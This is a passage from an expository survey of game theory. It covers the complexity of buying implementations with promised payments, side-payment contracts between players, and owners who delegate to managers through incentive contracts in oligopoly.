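A formula gives the price of a single profile, but no one has found an efficient way to calculate the price of an arbitrary target set. *Game Implementation* proved that finding the cheapest promise is NP-hard, even with two players. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. No one knows whether fast methods exist for all of those problems.

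### Choosing what dominates what

In an exact implementation, which keeps every wanted strategy undominated, each unwanted strategy needs a wanted one to dominate it. Eidenbenz and colleagues noted that once the promiser has assigned each unwanted strategy to a wanted one, the cheapest payments follow by subtraction. If $S(o_i)$ is the set of strategies that $o_i$ has to dominate, player $i$ needs an offer of

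$$V_i(o_i, o_{-i}) = \max\Big\{0,\ \max_{s \in S(o_i)} U_i(s, o_{-i}) - U_i(o_i, o_{-i})\Big\}$$

at each target profile. The difficulty is finding the right assignment, as this game illustrates:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **C** | 3, 0 | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the promiser wants to eliminate C and Right and keep every other strategy undominated. The promiser can make A dominate C by offering Row 3 for playing A against Centre, or make B dominate C by offering Row 3 for playing B against Left. Similarly, the promiser can make Left dominate Right by offering Column 3 for playing Left against B, or make Centre dominate Right by offering Column 3 for playing Centre against A.

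Each of these choices costs 3 on its own. If the promiser chooses A and Left, the two offers apply to different profiles, so it owes at most 3. If it chooses A and Centre, both offers fall due when the players choose that pair, so it owes 6. The best choice for one player therefore depends on the choice for the other. With two players who each have five wanted and ten unwanted strategies, there are about 95 trillion joint assignments.

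In an ordinary implementation, the promiser must also choose which wanted strategies to keep, since dropping one can reduce the cost of offers to the other players to zero.

### A faulty proof and a faulty algorithm

In 2004, Monderer and Tennenholtz stated that the general problem was NP-hard and that exact implementation was easy. Eidenbenz and colleagues found errors in both arguments.

The hardness proof started from satisfiability, the standard NP-hard problem of deciding whether all the conditions in a list can hold together. Each condition requires at least one of several statements to be true. Monderer and Tennenholtz translated each list into a two-player game that was supposed to have a promise costing at most 2 exactly when all the conditions could hold together. But such a promise exists for every list. The target contains a profile from which one player could gain 1 by deviating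 and the other nothing, so by the price formula for single profiles, the promiser can always implement that profile for 1.

Monderer and Tennenholtz's algorithm for exact implementation raises one player's payments at all target profiles together until every unwanted strategy of that player is dominated, then does the same for the other player. In the game with A, B and C, it would offer each player 3 at all four target profiles and return a cost of 6, twice the minimum. In Eidenbenz and colleagues' counterexample, it returns 5, although the minimum is 3.

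Eidenbenz and colleagues conjectured that both problems were NP-hard. They could prove hardness only for a different measure, the average payment when players choose at random among their undominated strategies. Their proof uses set cover, the problem of covering a list of elements with as few sets as possible. Each element becomes an unwanted strategy and each set a wanted one, and a payment of 1 in a particular column makes a set's strategy dominate the strategies of all its elements. In their example, the elements are the numbers 1 to 5 and the sets are {1, 4}, {2, 4}, {2, 3, 5} and {1, 2, 3}. Two payments are enough, because {1, 4} and {2, 3, 5} cover all five numbers. Minimising the average payment is therefore as hard as finding the smallest cover. This holds for exact implementation with two players and for ordinary implementation with three.

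### From six players to two

*Complexity and Algorithms of K-implementation* (Deng, Tang and Zheng, 2016) settled the open question about the largest payment with two new proofs based on satisfiability. In the version with six players, three players have a strategy for each statement and another for its negation. With a very small budget, the promiser can eliminate either strategy but not both, and eliminating one marks the corresponding statement or negation as true. A fourth player has an unwanted strategy for each condition, which pays off only when the other three play the strategies for the statements in that condition. The promiser can eliminate the unwanted strategy within the budget only if it has eliminated at least one of those strategies, which means that the condition holds.

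This proof works whether or not mixed strategies can dominate. Deng and colleagues' proof for two players requires mixed strategies, because it takes a mixture of three other strategies to eliminate a condition's strategy. They also stated that the two-player problem remains hard if players repeatedly eliminate strictly dominated strategies.

*Game Implementation* then settled the case with two players, pure strategies and a budget of zero. It also proved that exact implementation is NP-hard for two players, confirming Eidenbenz and colleagues' other conjecture.

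Finding the cheapest promise can still be hard when each player has only two strategies, if there are many players. A full payoff table for 30 such players would have more than a billion strategy profiles. If each player's payoff depends only on their own strategy and those of three others, the game can be described with 16 numbers per player, or 480 in all. *Game Implementation* proved that finding the cheapest promise is NP-hard even for games of this kind.

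Measures of leverage compare a promise's effect on the players with its cost. Eidenbenz and colleagues had shown that if computing the cost of a target set is NP-hard, computing its leverage is too.

### How a promise encodes a cover

The zero-budget proof in *Game Implementation* starts from the following problem. Given a set of elements and a list of triples of them, can we choose triples that together contain every element exactly once? This is NP-hard even if every element appears in exactly three triples. For example, if the elements are 1 to 6 and the triples are 123, 456, 124, 356, 135 and 246, one solution is to choose 123 and 456.

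In the corresponding game, both players have the same strategies. A player can name an element alone, which is unwanted, or name it together with a triple that contains it, which is wanted. In the example each player has 6 unwanted and 18 wanted strategies. This is a small part of Row's payoffs:

| | 1 in 123 | 1 in 124 | 1 in 135 | 2 in 123 | 2 in 124 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 alone** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
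| **1 in 123** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **1 in 124** | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **1 in 135** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the promiser wants "1 in 123" to dominate "1 alone". "1 in 123" pays less whenever Column names 124 or 135, the other triples that contain 1. The promiser can offer to make up the difference, but the offers cost nothing only if Column never names those triples. To keep the offers free, choosing a triple for one element must therefore rule out every other triple that contains it, and no two triples still in use can overlap.

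Column's payoffs ensure that no element is left out. When Row names an element with a triple, Column gets 1 for naming the next element, alone or with any triple, where 1 follows 6. If Row might name 1, the promiser can eliminate Column's "2 alone" for free only by leaving Column a strategy that names 2 with a triple. Row must then keep the same strategy, because Row's "2 alone" earns a payoff of 2 against Column's strategy and no other wanted strategy earns as much. Since Row might now name 2, Column needs a strategy that names 3 with a triple, and so on around the circle. A free promise therefore assigns every element to a triple, and because the triples don't overlap, they solve the puzzle.

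A solution also yields a promise that costs nothing. If the solution is 123 and 456, the promiser can offer a large sum to a player who names either of these triples when the other player names a different one. Every strategy that names an element alone or with a different triple is then dominated, so the promiser never has to pay.

If the puzzle has no solution, any promise that implements the target costs at least 1, because every shortfall in this game is at least 1. If the puzzle has a solution, the lowest cost is zero, so a method that always came within a fixed multiple of the lowest cost would have to find a promise that costs zero. A fast method of this kind would therefore determine whether the puzzle has a solution, so none exists unless every NP problem has a fast method.

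### Why some cases are easy

For a single profile, each player has only one wanted strategy, so there is nothing to assign and the price formula gives the answer directly.

Checking whether a given rectangular set meets the zero-cost condition is easy too, because with no payments inside the set, the promiser can look for a substitute for each unwanted strategy separately. Finding such a set within a larger target is hard. In the example with six elements, the target contains about 69 billion rectangular sets.

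Exact implementation does not involve this search, because the set is fixed, but it becomes hard when the promiser has money to spend and the payments can coincide, as in the game with A, B and C. *Game Implementation* proves this using a budget of 1 and a problem about colouring the points of a network with three colours.

It is less clear whether the general problem is in NP. Deng and colleagues called it NP-complete, meaning both NP-hard and in NP, arguing that a proposed promise is quick to check. *Game Implementation* claims only NP-hardness and treats membership in NP as unproved. Membership also requires a suitable promise whose numbers are short enough to write down. For a full payoff table of rational numbers and dominance by pure strategies, linear programming appears to guarantee one. Once we specify which strategies dominate which, and where each undominated strategy beats its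 rivals, the remaining conditions on the payments are linear inequalities, which have a short solution if they have any. Checking may itself be hard in a game with many players, each affected by only a few others, because the cost is the largest total payment over an enormous number of profiles.

### What can be computed

For exact implementation with few players and strategies, it is feasible to try every assignment. Eidenbenz and colleagues proposed a search of this kind, but it could leave wanted strategies dominated. *Game Implementation* corrected it by rescuing those strategies with free offers. The number of assignments is

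$$\prod_i |O_i|^{|X_i \setminus O_i|},$$

and the work for each grows only polynomially with the size of the payoff table. Two players with three wanted and three unwanted strategies each have 729 assignments. With five of each, they have almost 10 million.

The proof in *Game Implementation* covers only equitable games, but the same search finds the exact price whenever every player has at least one off-target combination, because one such combination is enough for a free rescue.

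Deng and colleagues turned to a related problem, minimising the largest payment to any one player instead of the largest total. This is also NP-hard, but it can be written as a mixed-integer linear program, a standard form for which good software exists. With two players and payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, let $A_{ij}$ be Row's payoff from strategy $i$ against Column's strategy $j$. Let $c_j$ be 1 if $j$ remains possible and 0 if the promise eliminates it. For each of Row's strategies $k$, the program looks for a mixture of Row's remaining strategies, with probabilities $p^k_i$, such that

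$$\sum_i p^k_i A_{ij} + \varepsilon + (1 - c_j) \geq A_{kj} \quad \text{for every } j.$$

The mixture, together with a payment of $\varepsilon$, must do at least as well as $k$ against every strategy that Column might play. For the strategies Column won't play, $1 - c_j$ represents a promised payment that never has to be paid. A remaining strategy can meet the condition with a mixture that consists only of itself. Matching conditions apply to Column's strategies, and the program chooses the remaining strategies and the mixtures to minimize $\varepsilon$. Restricting each mixture to a single strategy gives the version for dominance by pure strategies.

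A single number is enough because paying every player $\varepsilon$ at every remaining profile does not increase the largest individual payment. It may increase the total, but with $n$ players the total is at most $n\varepsilon$. No promise can have a total below the smallest possible $\varepsilon$, so paying every player that amount costs at most $n$ times the minimum total.

The search is much easier in supermodular games, where strategies have an order and a higher strategy becomes more attractive as the others choose higher ones. Deciding how much to invest in a network that becomes more useful as others invest more could be such a game. Deng and colleagues proved that when each player's wanted strategies are consecutive, filling any gaps between the strategies a promise keeps does not raise the largest individual payment. Eliminating a strategy below the kept range requires the largest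 payment when the others play their lowest remaining strategies, and eliminating one above it requires the largest payment when they play their highest. Filling the gaps does not change these lowest and highest strategies, so only unbroken ranges need checking. For two players with twenty wanted strategies each, this reduces the number of rectangular sets to check from more than a trillion to 44,100.

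Deng and colleagues tested the integer program on two-player games with payoffs drawn at random between 0 and 1. For each size they generated 20 games, in which each strategy had a one-half chance of being wanted. On a personal computer, the program took an average of 0.09 seconds with 10 strategies per player, 9.7 seconds with 40 and 216 seconds with 70. An exhaustive search based on Eidenbenz and colleagues' algorithm took an average of 580 seconds with nine strategies per player.

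They tested the program on 500 games with ten strategies per player, of which one to five were wanted. For this test, it set a separate limit for each player and minimised the sum of the limits. With dominance by pure strategies, its result averaged 1.0077 times the cost found by exhaustive search. With mixtures allowed, it averaged 0.9975 times that cost, because mixtures sometimes make a cheaper promise possible. The flaw in the exhaustive search does not matter here, because an ordinary implementation may leave wanted strategies dominated. The average overpayment was far below the guaranteed maximum of a factor of 2, but the games had independent random payoffs, which may lack the interlocking choices on which the hardness proofs depend.

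### Assuming equilibrium instead

The problem can remain hard under stronger assumptions about the players. In *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024) studied a leader who commits to both a strategy and payments, after which the other players reach an equilibrium.

With one follower, the best commitment is easy to find. If the leader commits to a pure strategy, inducing a particular response costs exactly what the follower could gain by switching to its best alternative. The leader can calculate this cost for every outcome and pick the one that is most profitable after the payment. If the leader commits to a mixed strategy, it can solve a linear program for each possible response and pick the best result.

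With two followers who choose simultaneously, the problem is NP-hard, even assuming they play whichever Nash equilibrium is best for the leader. It is hard even if the leader has only one strategy and so, like an outsider, can only promise payments. But if the leader can also send the followers private signals to coordinate their choices, linear programming finds the best commitment efficiently for any number of players. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that signals no longer make the problem easy when a follower has private information about their own preferences. The problem is then hard even with one follower.

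*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) considers players who commit to payments over several rounds. The number of rounds its protocols need grows at most in proportion to

$$\frac{n\, U_{\max}\, A_{\max}}{\delta},$$

where $n$ is the number of players, $U_{\max}$ the largest payoff in the original game, $A_{\max}$ the largest number of strategies any player has, and $\delta$ a positive parameter of the protocol. Halving $\delta$ doubles this bound, and the paper gives no explicit value for how small $\delta$ must be. The instructions are explicit as long as everyone follows them. If someone deviates, the players have to find an equilibrium that punishes the deviation, which means solving a system of polynomial equations.

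## Promises made by the players to one another

An outsider's promise brings new money into a game, but a player's promise only moves money between players. If player 1 promises $V_i(s)$ to each other player $i$ at profile $s$, the payoffs there become

$$U_i(s) + V_i(s) \ \text{ for } i \neq 1, \qquad U_1(s) - \sum_{i \neq 1} V_i(s) \ \text{ for player 1.}$$

Payments between players leave the total payoff at each strategy profile unchanged. Each payment lowers the promiser's payoff wherever it is due, so a promise can change which strategies are dominated for the promiser as well as for the recipient.

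### A promiser who also plays

Anderson, Shoham and Altman (2010), in *Internal Implementation*, moved Monderer and Tennenholtz's promiser into the game. Player 1 commits to payments to the others, and then everyone plays, including player 1. To make $z_i$ dominant for all the others, player 1 has to pay at $z$

$$\sum_{i \neq 1} \max_{x_i} \big[ U_i(x_i, z_{-i}) - U_i(z_i, z_{-i}) \big].$$

This is the outsider's price without player 1's own gain from deviating. Player 1 does not have to pay anyone to choose $z_1$, but may still be tempted to choose another strategy.

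The running prisoner's dilemma shows the problem. Suppose Row promises Column 2.1 for cooperating if Row cooperates and 3.1 for cooperating if Row defects. The modified game is:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 4.9, 9.1 | 0, 9 |
| **Row defects** | 5.9, 3.1 | 3, 3 |

Cooperation is now strictly dominant for Column. Row still prefers to defect and gets 5.9, up from 3 under mutual defection. Column gets 3.1, barely more than before. The total rises from 6 to 9 but is still well below the 14 from mutual cooperation.

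Row could make a further promise that rules out defecting. If Row also offers Column 4 whenever Row defects, whatever Column does, defecting pays Row only 1.9 or −1, and cooperating becomes strictly dominant for Row too. The extra offer leaves Column's comparisons unchanged, because Column receives it for either choice. But Row has no wish to make this promise, since mutual cooperation would then leave Row with 4.9. These are Row's options when the payments are as small as possible:

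| Profile | Row's own payoff | Payment to Column | Row keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Only Row cooperates | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Column cooperates | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Both defect | 3 | 0 | 3 |

In any two-by-two game, whichever strategy Row plays, paying Column to switch away from a best response is worthwhile only if Row gains more from the switch than Column loses. In the game with a fast and a slow service provider, Agent 1 can promise Agent 2 just over 4 if both use the slow provider. This makes the slow provider dominant for Agent 2, so Agent 1 uses the fast one, gets 6 and owes nothing.

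In a two-player game with any number of strategies, the most that Row can secure is

$$\max_{z_1} \Big[ \max_{z_2} \big( U_1(z_1, z_2) + U_2(z_1, z_2) \big) - \max_{x_2} U_2(z_1, x_2) \Big].$$

For each of Row's strategies, Row finds the response by Column that gives the two players the largest total payoff. Row leaves Column the most that Column could have received without the promise, and keeps the rest. A promise that leaves Column several undominated strategies can't guarantee Row more, because at least one of those strategies is a best response to $z_1$ in the modified game, and playing it against $z_1$ gives Column at least the amount subtracted in the formula. According to Sauerberg and Oesterheld, Anderson and colleagues also set out to maximise the amount Row is guaranteed.

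In a zero-sum game the two payoffs always add up to zero, so the formula becomes

$$\max_{z_1} \min_{x_2} U_1(z_1, x_2),$$

which Row can guarantee without promising anything. Whatever Row gains from a change in Column's choice, Column loses, and Row has to make up the loss.

A promise can also make the players much worse off in total, as in this game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 10, 100 | 0, 0 |
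| **Bottom** | 0, 1 | 12, 0 |

Left strictly dominates Right for Column, so Row plays Top, and the payoffs are 10 for Row and 100 for Column, a total of 110. If Row promises Column 100.1 for playing Right against Top and 1.1 for playing Right against Bottom, Right becomes strictly dominant. Row then switches to Bottom, pays 1.1 and keeps 10.9, a gain of 0.9. Column's payoff falls from 100 to 1.1, and the total falls to 12. Replacing the 100 with a larger number can make the loss arbitrarily large. Row's promise for Right against Top must grow with it, but Row never has to pay that amount because Row plays Bottom.

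### Committing to a strategy as well

A player who promises to pay heavily for playing anything except $z_1$ has in effect committed to $z_1$. Promises can't so easily replace a commitment to a mixed strategy. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example, shown here with two of the columns swapped, in which Row, the leader, can commit to both payments and a mixture:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
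| **Top** | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | −1, −2 |
| **Bottom** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 2 |

Without any commitment, Row plays Bottom, Column responds with Right, and Row gets 0. Row would like Column to play Left. If Row plays Bottom for certain, Row must promise Column 2 for playing Left, because Column could get 2 from Right, and this leaves Row no better off. If Row commits to a mixture but promises no money, Column never chooses Left, since Middle is at least as good against Top and better against Bottom.

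Now suppose Row commits to playing Top with probability one third and Bottom with probability two thirds, and promises to pay 1 to Column if the outcome is Bottom and Left. Each of Column's strategies has an expected payoff of two thirds, so a slightly larger promise would make Left strictly best. Row gets −1 a third of the time and 1 otherwise, an average of one third. Row gives up some payoff by sometimes playing Top, but this makes Right less attractive to Column, so a smaller promise is enough to get Column to play Left.

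This works only if Column trusts the probabilities without seeing which strategy Row has drawn. Sauerberg and Oesterheld have in mind followers who know how often the leader has taken each action in the past. If Column sees Row's choice before moving, mixing doesn't help Row.

A leader who can commit to a mixture never does worse than in the original game's best Nash equilibrium, because the leader can commit to their part in it and pay nothing. A leader limited to pure strategies may do worse. In matching pennies, for example, a player who commits to heads is sure to lose unless they pay the other player not to take advantage. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider three players who commit one after another. Linear programming finds the best commitments efficiently if the players commit to pure strategies, but finding them is NP-hard if the players can commit to mixtures.

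### Everyone promises at once

In *Endogenous games and mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2005) let every player promise payments to the others. In the first stage, all the players simultaneously announce binding promises, and the payments can depend on the whole strategy profile. In the second stage, they see all the promises and play the game with the payments added to its payoffs. Jackson and Wilkie looked for subgame-perfect equilibria, in which the players' choices form a Nash equilibrium after every possible set of promises and no player gains by announcing a different promise.

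In the running prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium outcome of this two-stage game. Suppose each player promises to pay the other 4 for defecting against a cooperator:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 7, 7 | 4, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 4 | 3, 3 |

Cooperation is strictly dominant for both players. Row's own promise removes the advantage of defecting when Column cooperates, and Column's promise protects Row if Row cooperates and Column defects. An outsider, who can only reward cooperation, would have to pay 4 for this outcome. The players pay nothing because each can promise what amounts to a fine on their own defection.

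Neither player can gain by announcing a different promise. If Row changes its promise and still cooperates with some probability, Row gets at most 7, because cooperating earns at most 7 against a cooperator and at most 4 against a defector. If Row always defects, the players' total is at most 9. Column can get at least 3 by defecting too, which leaves at most 6 for Row.

Qin (2005), in *Penalties and Rewards As Inducements To Cooperate*, studied players who can promise only penalties of this form. In this game, any penalty from 2 to 7 for each player supports cooperation. The lower limit is what a defector gains by betraying a cooperator. The upper limit is what the betrayed player loses, since with a higher penalty that player would rather be betrayed and collect the money. Contract lawyers call the first amount disgorgement, which takes away the profit from a breach, and the second expectation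 damages, which put the victim in the position that performance would have brought. Common-law courts refuse to enforce an agreed penalty that appears to exceed the actual harm, and Qin's upper limit gives some support to this rule.

Unrestricted promises do not always lead to cooperation. If the payoff of a lone defector in the prisoner's dilemma rises from 9 to 12 and the other payoffs stay the same, mutual cooperation still gives the largest total, 14. But if Column promises nothing, Row can now promise Column 5.1 for cooperating when Row cooperates and 3.1 for cooperating when Row defects. Cooperation is then strictly dominant for Column, so Row defects and keeps 8.9 after paying Column 3.1.

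Column might try to prevent this by promising to pay Row 50 whenever Column cooperates and Row defects. Row's offer of 3.1 would then be far too small to make Column cooperate. Row can respond by promising to return the 50 in that case, so that the two payments cancel and the offer of 3.1 works as before. Row can return every other payment from Column in the same way, so Row can secure 8.9 against any definite promise by Column, and Column can do the same against Row. For both to get 8.9, they would need a total of 17.8, but no profile gives them more than 14. Whatever pair of promises they make, at least one player would have done better with a different promise, so no pair can support mutual cooperation in equilibrium.

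With three or more players, this way of undoing a promise is no longer free. Column can promise the 50 to a third player instead, and Row, who doesn't receive that money, could compensate Column only with Row's own money. Jackson and Wilkie found that with at least three players, promises can support an efficient outcome if the original game has a pure equilibrium. But promises can also protect any pure Nash equilibrium of the original game, however inefficient.

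An efficient outcome may divide the gains very unevenly. Okada (2018), in *Non-cooperative Bargaining for Side Payments Contract*, illustrates this with a steel mill that pollutes a neighbouring laundry. The mill chooses an output $x$ between 0 and 1, which gives it $1 - (1-x)^2$ and the laundry $1 - x$. Without a promised payment, the mill produces 1, and the payoffs are 1 and 0. The total is largest at an output of 0.5, where the payoffs are 0.75 and 0.5. In Jackson and Wilkie's model, the laundry promises the mill 0.25 for producing 0.5. This just covers the mill's loss, so the laundry keeps the whole gain of 0.25. Okada argues that if the contract needed the mill's consent, an equal division of the gain would be more natural, with 1.125 for the mill and 0.125 for the laundry.

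### The compensation mechanism

In 1994, the economist Hal Varian proposed a more structured procedure called the compensation mechanism. In the version for the prisoner's dilemma that Qin analyses, each player promises to pay the other a single reward for cooperating. The reward can't depend on what the promiser does. The players see both offers before choosing whether to cooperate.

If both players in the original prisoner's dilemma offer 2.5, the modified game is:

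| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 7, 7 | 2.5, 6.5 |
| **Row defects** | 6.5, 2.5 | 3, 3 |

When both players cooperate, the two rewards cancel and each player has 7. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both Nash equilibria. The second equilibrium gives each player a reason not to lower their offer, because a player who offered less could expect the other to stop cooperating and would end up with 3.

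Qin's conditions allow any reward from 2 to 3 in this game. A reward below 2 doesn't cover the gain from defecting against a cooperator. A reward above 3 makes cooperation strictly dominant for the recipient, so the promiser could offer slightly less and still get cooperation. Within the range, only a reward of exactly 3 makes cooperation dominant, and only weakly. With smaller rewards, the mechanism works only if the players expect each other to cooperate, which is a stronger assumption than that they avoid dominated strategies.

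The restriction on promises helps in the version where a lone defector gets 12 and rewards of 5 from each player support cooperation. Under unrestricted promises, Row could make cooperation dominant for Column and then defect, paying only 3.1. Under the compensation mechanism, making cooperation strictly dominant for Column requires a reward of more than 5 that Row owes whether Row cooperates or defects, so Row would keep less than 7 by defecting.

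Ziss pointed out in 1997 that the mechanism doesn't work in every prisoner's dilemma. If Row's payoffs stay the same as in the running example, but Column gets 10 as a lone defector and 1 as a lone cooperator, then Column gains 3 by defecting against a cooperator and loses 2 by cooperating with a defector. Row gains 2 and loses 3 in the same situations.

Row has to offer Column 3 to stop Column from defecting against a cooperator. That is more than Column needs to cooperate with a defector, so mutual defection is no longer a threat and Column can safely cut its reward for Row to 2. Row then gets only 6 from mutual cooperation. Row can raise this to 6.9 by cutting its offer to Column from 3 to 2.1, because Column will still cooperate if Row is likely enough to defect. No pair of rewards is stable with both players cooperating.

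Qin proved that rewards can support cooperation only if two conditions hold. First, mutual cooperation must give the largest total payoff. Second, either both players must gain at least as much by betraying a cooperator as they lose by cooperating with a defector, or both must gain at most as much. Penalties can support cooperation under a different condition, and they work in the game where rewards fail. In that game, if Row promises to pay 3 for betraying Column and Column promises to pay 4 for betraying Row, cooperation is strictly dominant for both and no money changes hands.

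### Contracts that others can refuse

In Jackson and Wilkie's model, a player can't decline a payment and can only send the same amount back. In *Efficient equilibrium side contracts*, Yamada (2003) also lets players commit to rules for accepting or rejecting payments. When contracts can depend on one another in this way, any profile with the largest total payoff can be an equilibrium outcome. In *Alternate contracts for side payments*, Yamada (2005) found that two players who take turns making offers can sustain some efficient equilibria that simultaneous offers would upset.

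Paltseva and Ellingsen (2016), in *Confining the Coase Theorem*, replaced one-sided promises with contracts. The Coase theorem, associated with the economist Ronald Coase, is the claim that people who can bargain freely and without cost will reach an efficient outcome. In Paltseva and Ellingsen's model, the players first decide whether to join the negotiations. Those who join propose contracts, and each then chooses which ones to sign. A contract binds only if everyone who might pay or receive money under it has signed. Paltseva and Ellingsen set aside equilibria in which the players fail to sign a contract that would benefit them all.

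With two players, all the remaining equilibria are efficient, whether or not joining is compulsory. Unlike with one-sided promises, neither player can impose a scheme that leaves the other worse off than they would be without a contract. But if there are more than two players and joining is voluntary, a player may do better by not joining.

In one of their examples, which Okada retells, four people can each contribute to a public good. Suppose each has 10, and every unit contributed gives each of the four people 0.4. A contributor loses 0.6 on each unit, so contributing nothing is strictly dominant and leaves everyone with 10. If all four sign a contract to contribute everything, each gets 16.

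Now suppose one of the four players stays out of the contract. A unit contributed by the other three still brings those three 1.2 in total, so they gain by contracting among themselves to contribute everything. Each of them gets 12. The fourth gets 22, more than the 16 from joining, and so has a reason to stay out. Each of the three has a reason to stay in, because if one left, the remaining two would get back only 0.8 for every unit and would contribute nothing. The total payoff is therefore 58 instead of 64.

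Paltseva and Ellingsen see changing who owns the right to act as a remedy. If an action requires using an asset, collective ownership of the asset can prevent one person from free-riding on the others' agreement.

Okada addresses this problem by letting the negotiations continue. Once the three have a contract, bringing in the absentee would still gain 6 units. Dividing those units equally would give the latecomer 23.5 and the others 13.5 each. In Okada's model, a randomly chosen participant proposes a contract, all the other participants must accept it, and those who stayed out can join in a later round, with the existing contract as the starting point. If the chance that talks end after any round is small enough, there is an equilibrium in which everyone joins immediately. Under a further condition on what groups of players can gain together, everyone eventually joins in every equilibrium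 in which behaviour depends only on who has joined and what they have agreed. The first stage is still difficult because the latecomer gets a larger share, so each person would rather be the one who holds out.

Players could instead agree on a rule for sharing whatever they earn. In *Efficiency in strategic form games*, Li and Schweinzer (2013) study contracts that divide the total payoff at every profile according to what each player could have earned from their best deviation. A number in the contract determines the weight on these deviation payoffs, and a weight of zero means equal shares. One player proposes the number, and the contract takes effect only if everyone accepts.

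If the players in the running prisoner's dilemma split their total payoff equally, a lone defector and a lone cooperator each end up with 4.5. This has the same effect as a penalty of 4.5 for betraying a cooperator, and it makes cooperation strictly dominant. Equal sharing does not make cooperation dominant in one of Li and Schweinzer's examples, where mutual cooperation gives each player 5, mutual defection gives each 4, and a lone defector gets 6 while the cooperator gets 1. Equal sharing changes the last two payoffs to 3.5 each. Once both players have accepted the contract, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, but so is mutual defection, because a player who expects the other to defect still does better by defecting.

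## When a delegate acts on payoffs that are not the principal's

A company's owner wants profit, but the manager who sets its output wants whatever the employment contract rewards. When a delegate plays on behalf of someone else, called the principal, the game has two sets of payoffs. The delegate's *assigned payoffs*, set by a contract or instructions, determine which strategies the delegate avoids as dominated. The principal still judges the result by the original payoffs. By contrast, a player who receives a promised payment keeps the money, so the same modified payoffs determine that player's choices and measure how well the player does.

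A principal can benefit from having a delegate who acts on different payoffs. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* credits the economist Thomas Schelling with the idea that a player can gain from a device that commits them to a strategy, and gives the example of an agent with irreversible instructions.

### Managers who choose what their owners would not

John Vickers studied managers' incentives in this light in 1985. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, modelled two firms whose owners first choose contracts for their managers. The managers, who know each other's contracts, then compete. Each manager tries to maximise

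$$\alpha \times \text{profit} + (1 - \alpha) \times \text{sales revenue},$$

where the owner chooses $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 1, the manager cares only about profit, and a lower value rewards sales as well.

Suppose that the price of a product is 18 minus the two firms' total output and that each unit costs 6 to make. Firm 1 can make 4 or 6 units, and Firm 2 can make 3 or 4. These are their profits:

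| | Firm 2 makes 3 | Firm 2 makes 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 makes 4** | 20, 15 | 16, 16 |
| **Firm 1 makes 6** | 18, 9 | 12, 8 |

For Firm 1's owner, making 4 units strictly dominates making 6. If the owners run the firms themselves, Firm 2 expects Firm 1 to make 4 and also makes 4, so each earns 16.

Now Firm 1's owner hires a manager and announces a contract with $\alpha = 1/2$. The manager's assigned payoff is the average of profit and sales revenue:

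| | Firm 2 makes 3 | Firm 2 makes 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Manager makes 4** | 32 | 28 |
| **Manager makes 6** | 36 | 30 |

Producing 6 is strictly dominant for the manager, so Firm 2 can no longer expect Firm 1 to produce 4. Firm 2's best response to 6 is to produce 3. Firm 1's profit rises from 16 to 18, and Firm 2's falls from 16 to 9. Firm 1 gains even though its manager uses a strategy that is strictly dominated under the owner's payoffs, because dominance compares strategies against the same choice by the rival, and the contract changes that choice.

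Changing the manager's incentives need not cost the owner anything. In Fershtman and Judd's model, a manager receives a fixed salary plus a bonus, which is a share of the assigned payoff. The owner sets the salary so that total pay is just enough to attract the manager, so a larger bonus means a smaller salary. An outsider who wanted Firm 1's owner to produce 6 while Firm 2 produces 3 would have to pay the owner at least 2 to make up for the lost profit.

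If the firms can choose any output, $\alpha = 1/2$ is still the best contract for Firm 1's owner when Firm 2 maximises profit, and the outputs are still 6 and 3. If Firm 2's owner can also hire a manager, both owners choose $\alpha = 0.6$ in equilibrium, and each firm makes 4.8 units and earns 11.52. Both owners would be better off if neither rewarded sales, but each gains by rewarding sales when the other does not. Customers benefit because the price is 8.4, compared with 10 when neither owner rewards sales.

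The result reverses when firms selling different products compete by setting prices. A manager who charges more gives the rival a reason to charge more too, so owners discourage sales. Suppose each firm's sales equal 36 minus twice its own price plus the other firm's price, and each unit costs 3. Managers who maximise profit charge 14, and each firm earns 242. In the equilibrium with contracts, $\alpha$ is 1.5, which penalises sales revenue. Both managers charge 15, and each firm earns 252. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, also found that contracts make firms more competitive when they choose quantities, but make them behave more as if they were colluding when they set prices.

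An owner could instead order the manager to produce a fixed amount. If both owners in the first example order an output of 4, neither can gain by changing the order or the contract, because the other firm's output will not respond. Fershtman and Judd accept that owners would prefer this equilibrium, in which each would earn 16. They argue that owners who are uncertain about demand will avoid such orders, because they want managers to be able to adapt to what the managers learn. The incentive to distort contracts disappears as the number of competing firms grows, and a monopolist never has it.

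### Contracts that rivals cannot see

The gain in the first example depends on Firm 2 believing that the announced contract is the real one. If Firm 2 makes 3, Firm 1's owner would prefer an output of 4, which earns 20 instead of 18. The owner could secretly replace the contract with one that rewards only profit. Firm 2 can anticipate this, so it makes 4, and each firm earns 16 again. Even if Firm 2 has seen the first contract, the owner and manager could privately renegotiate it and share the extra 2, so the same problem arises.

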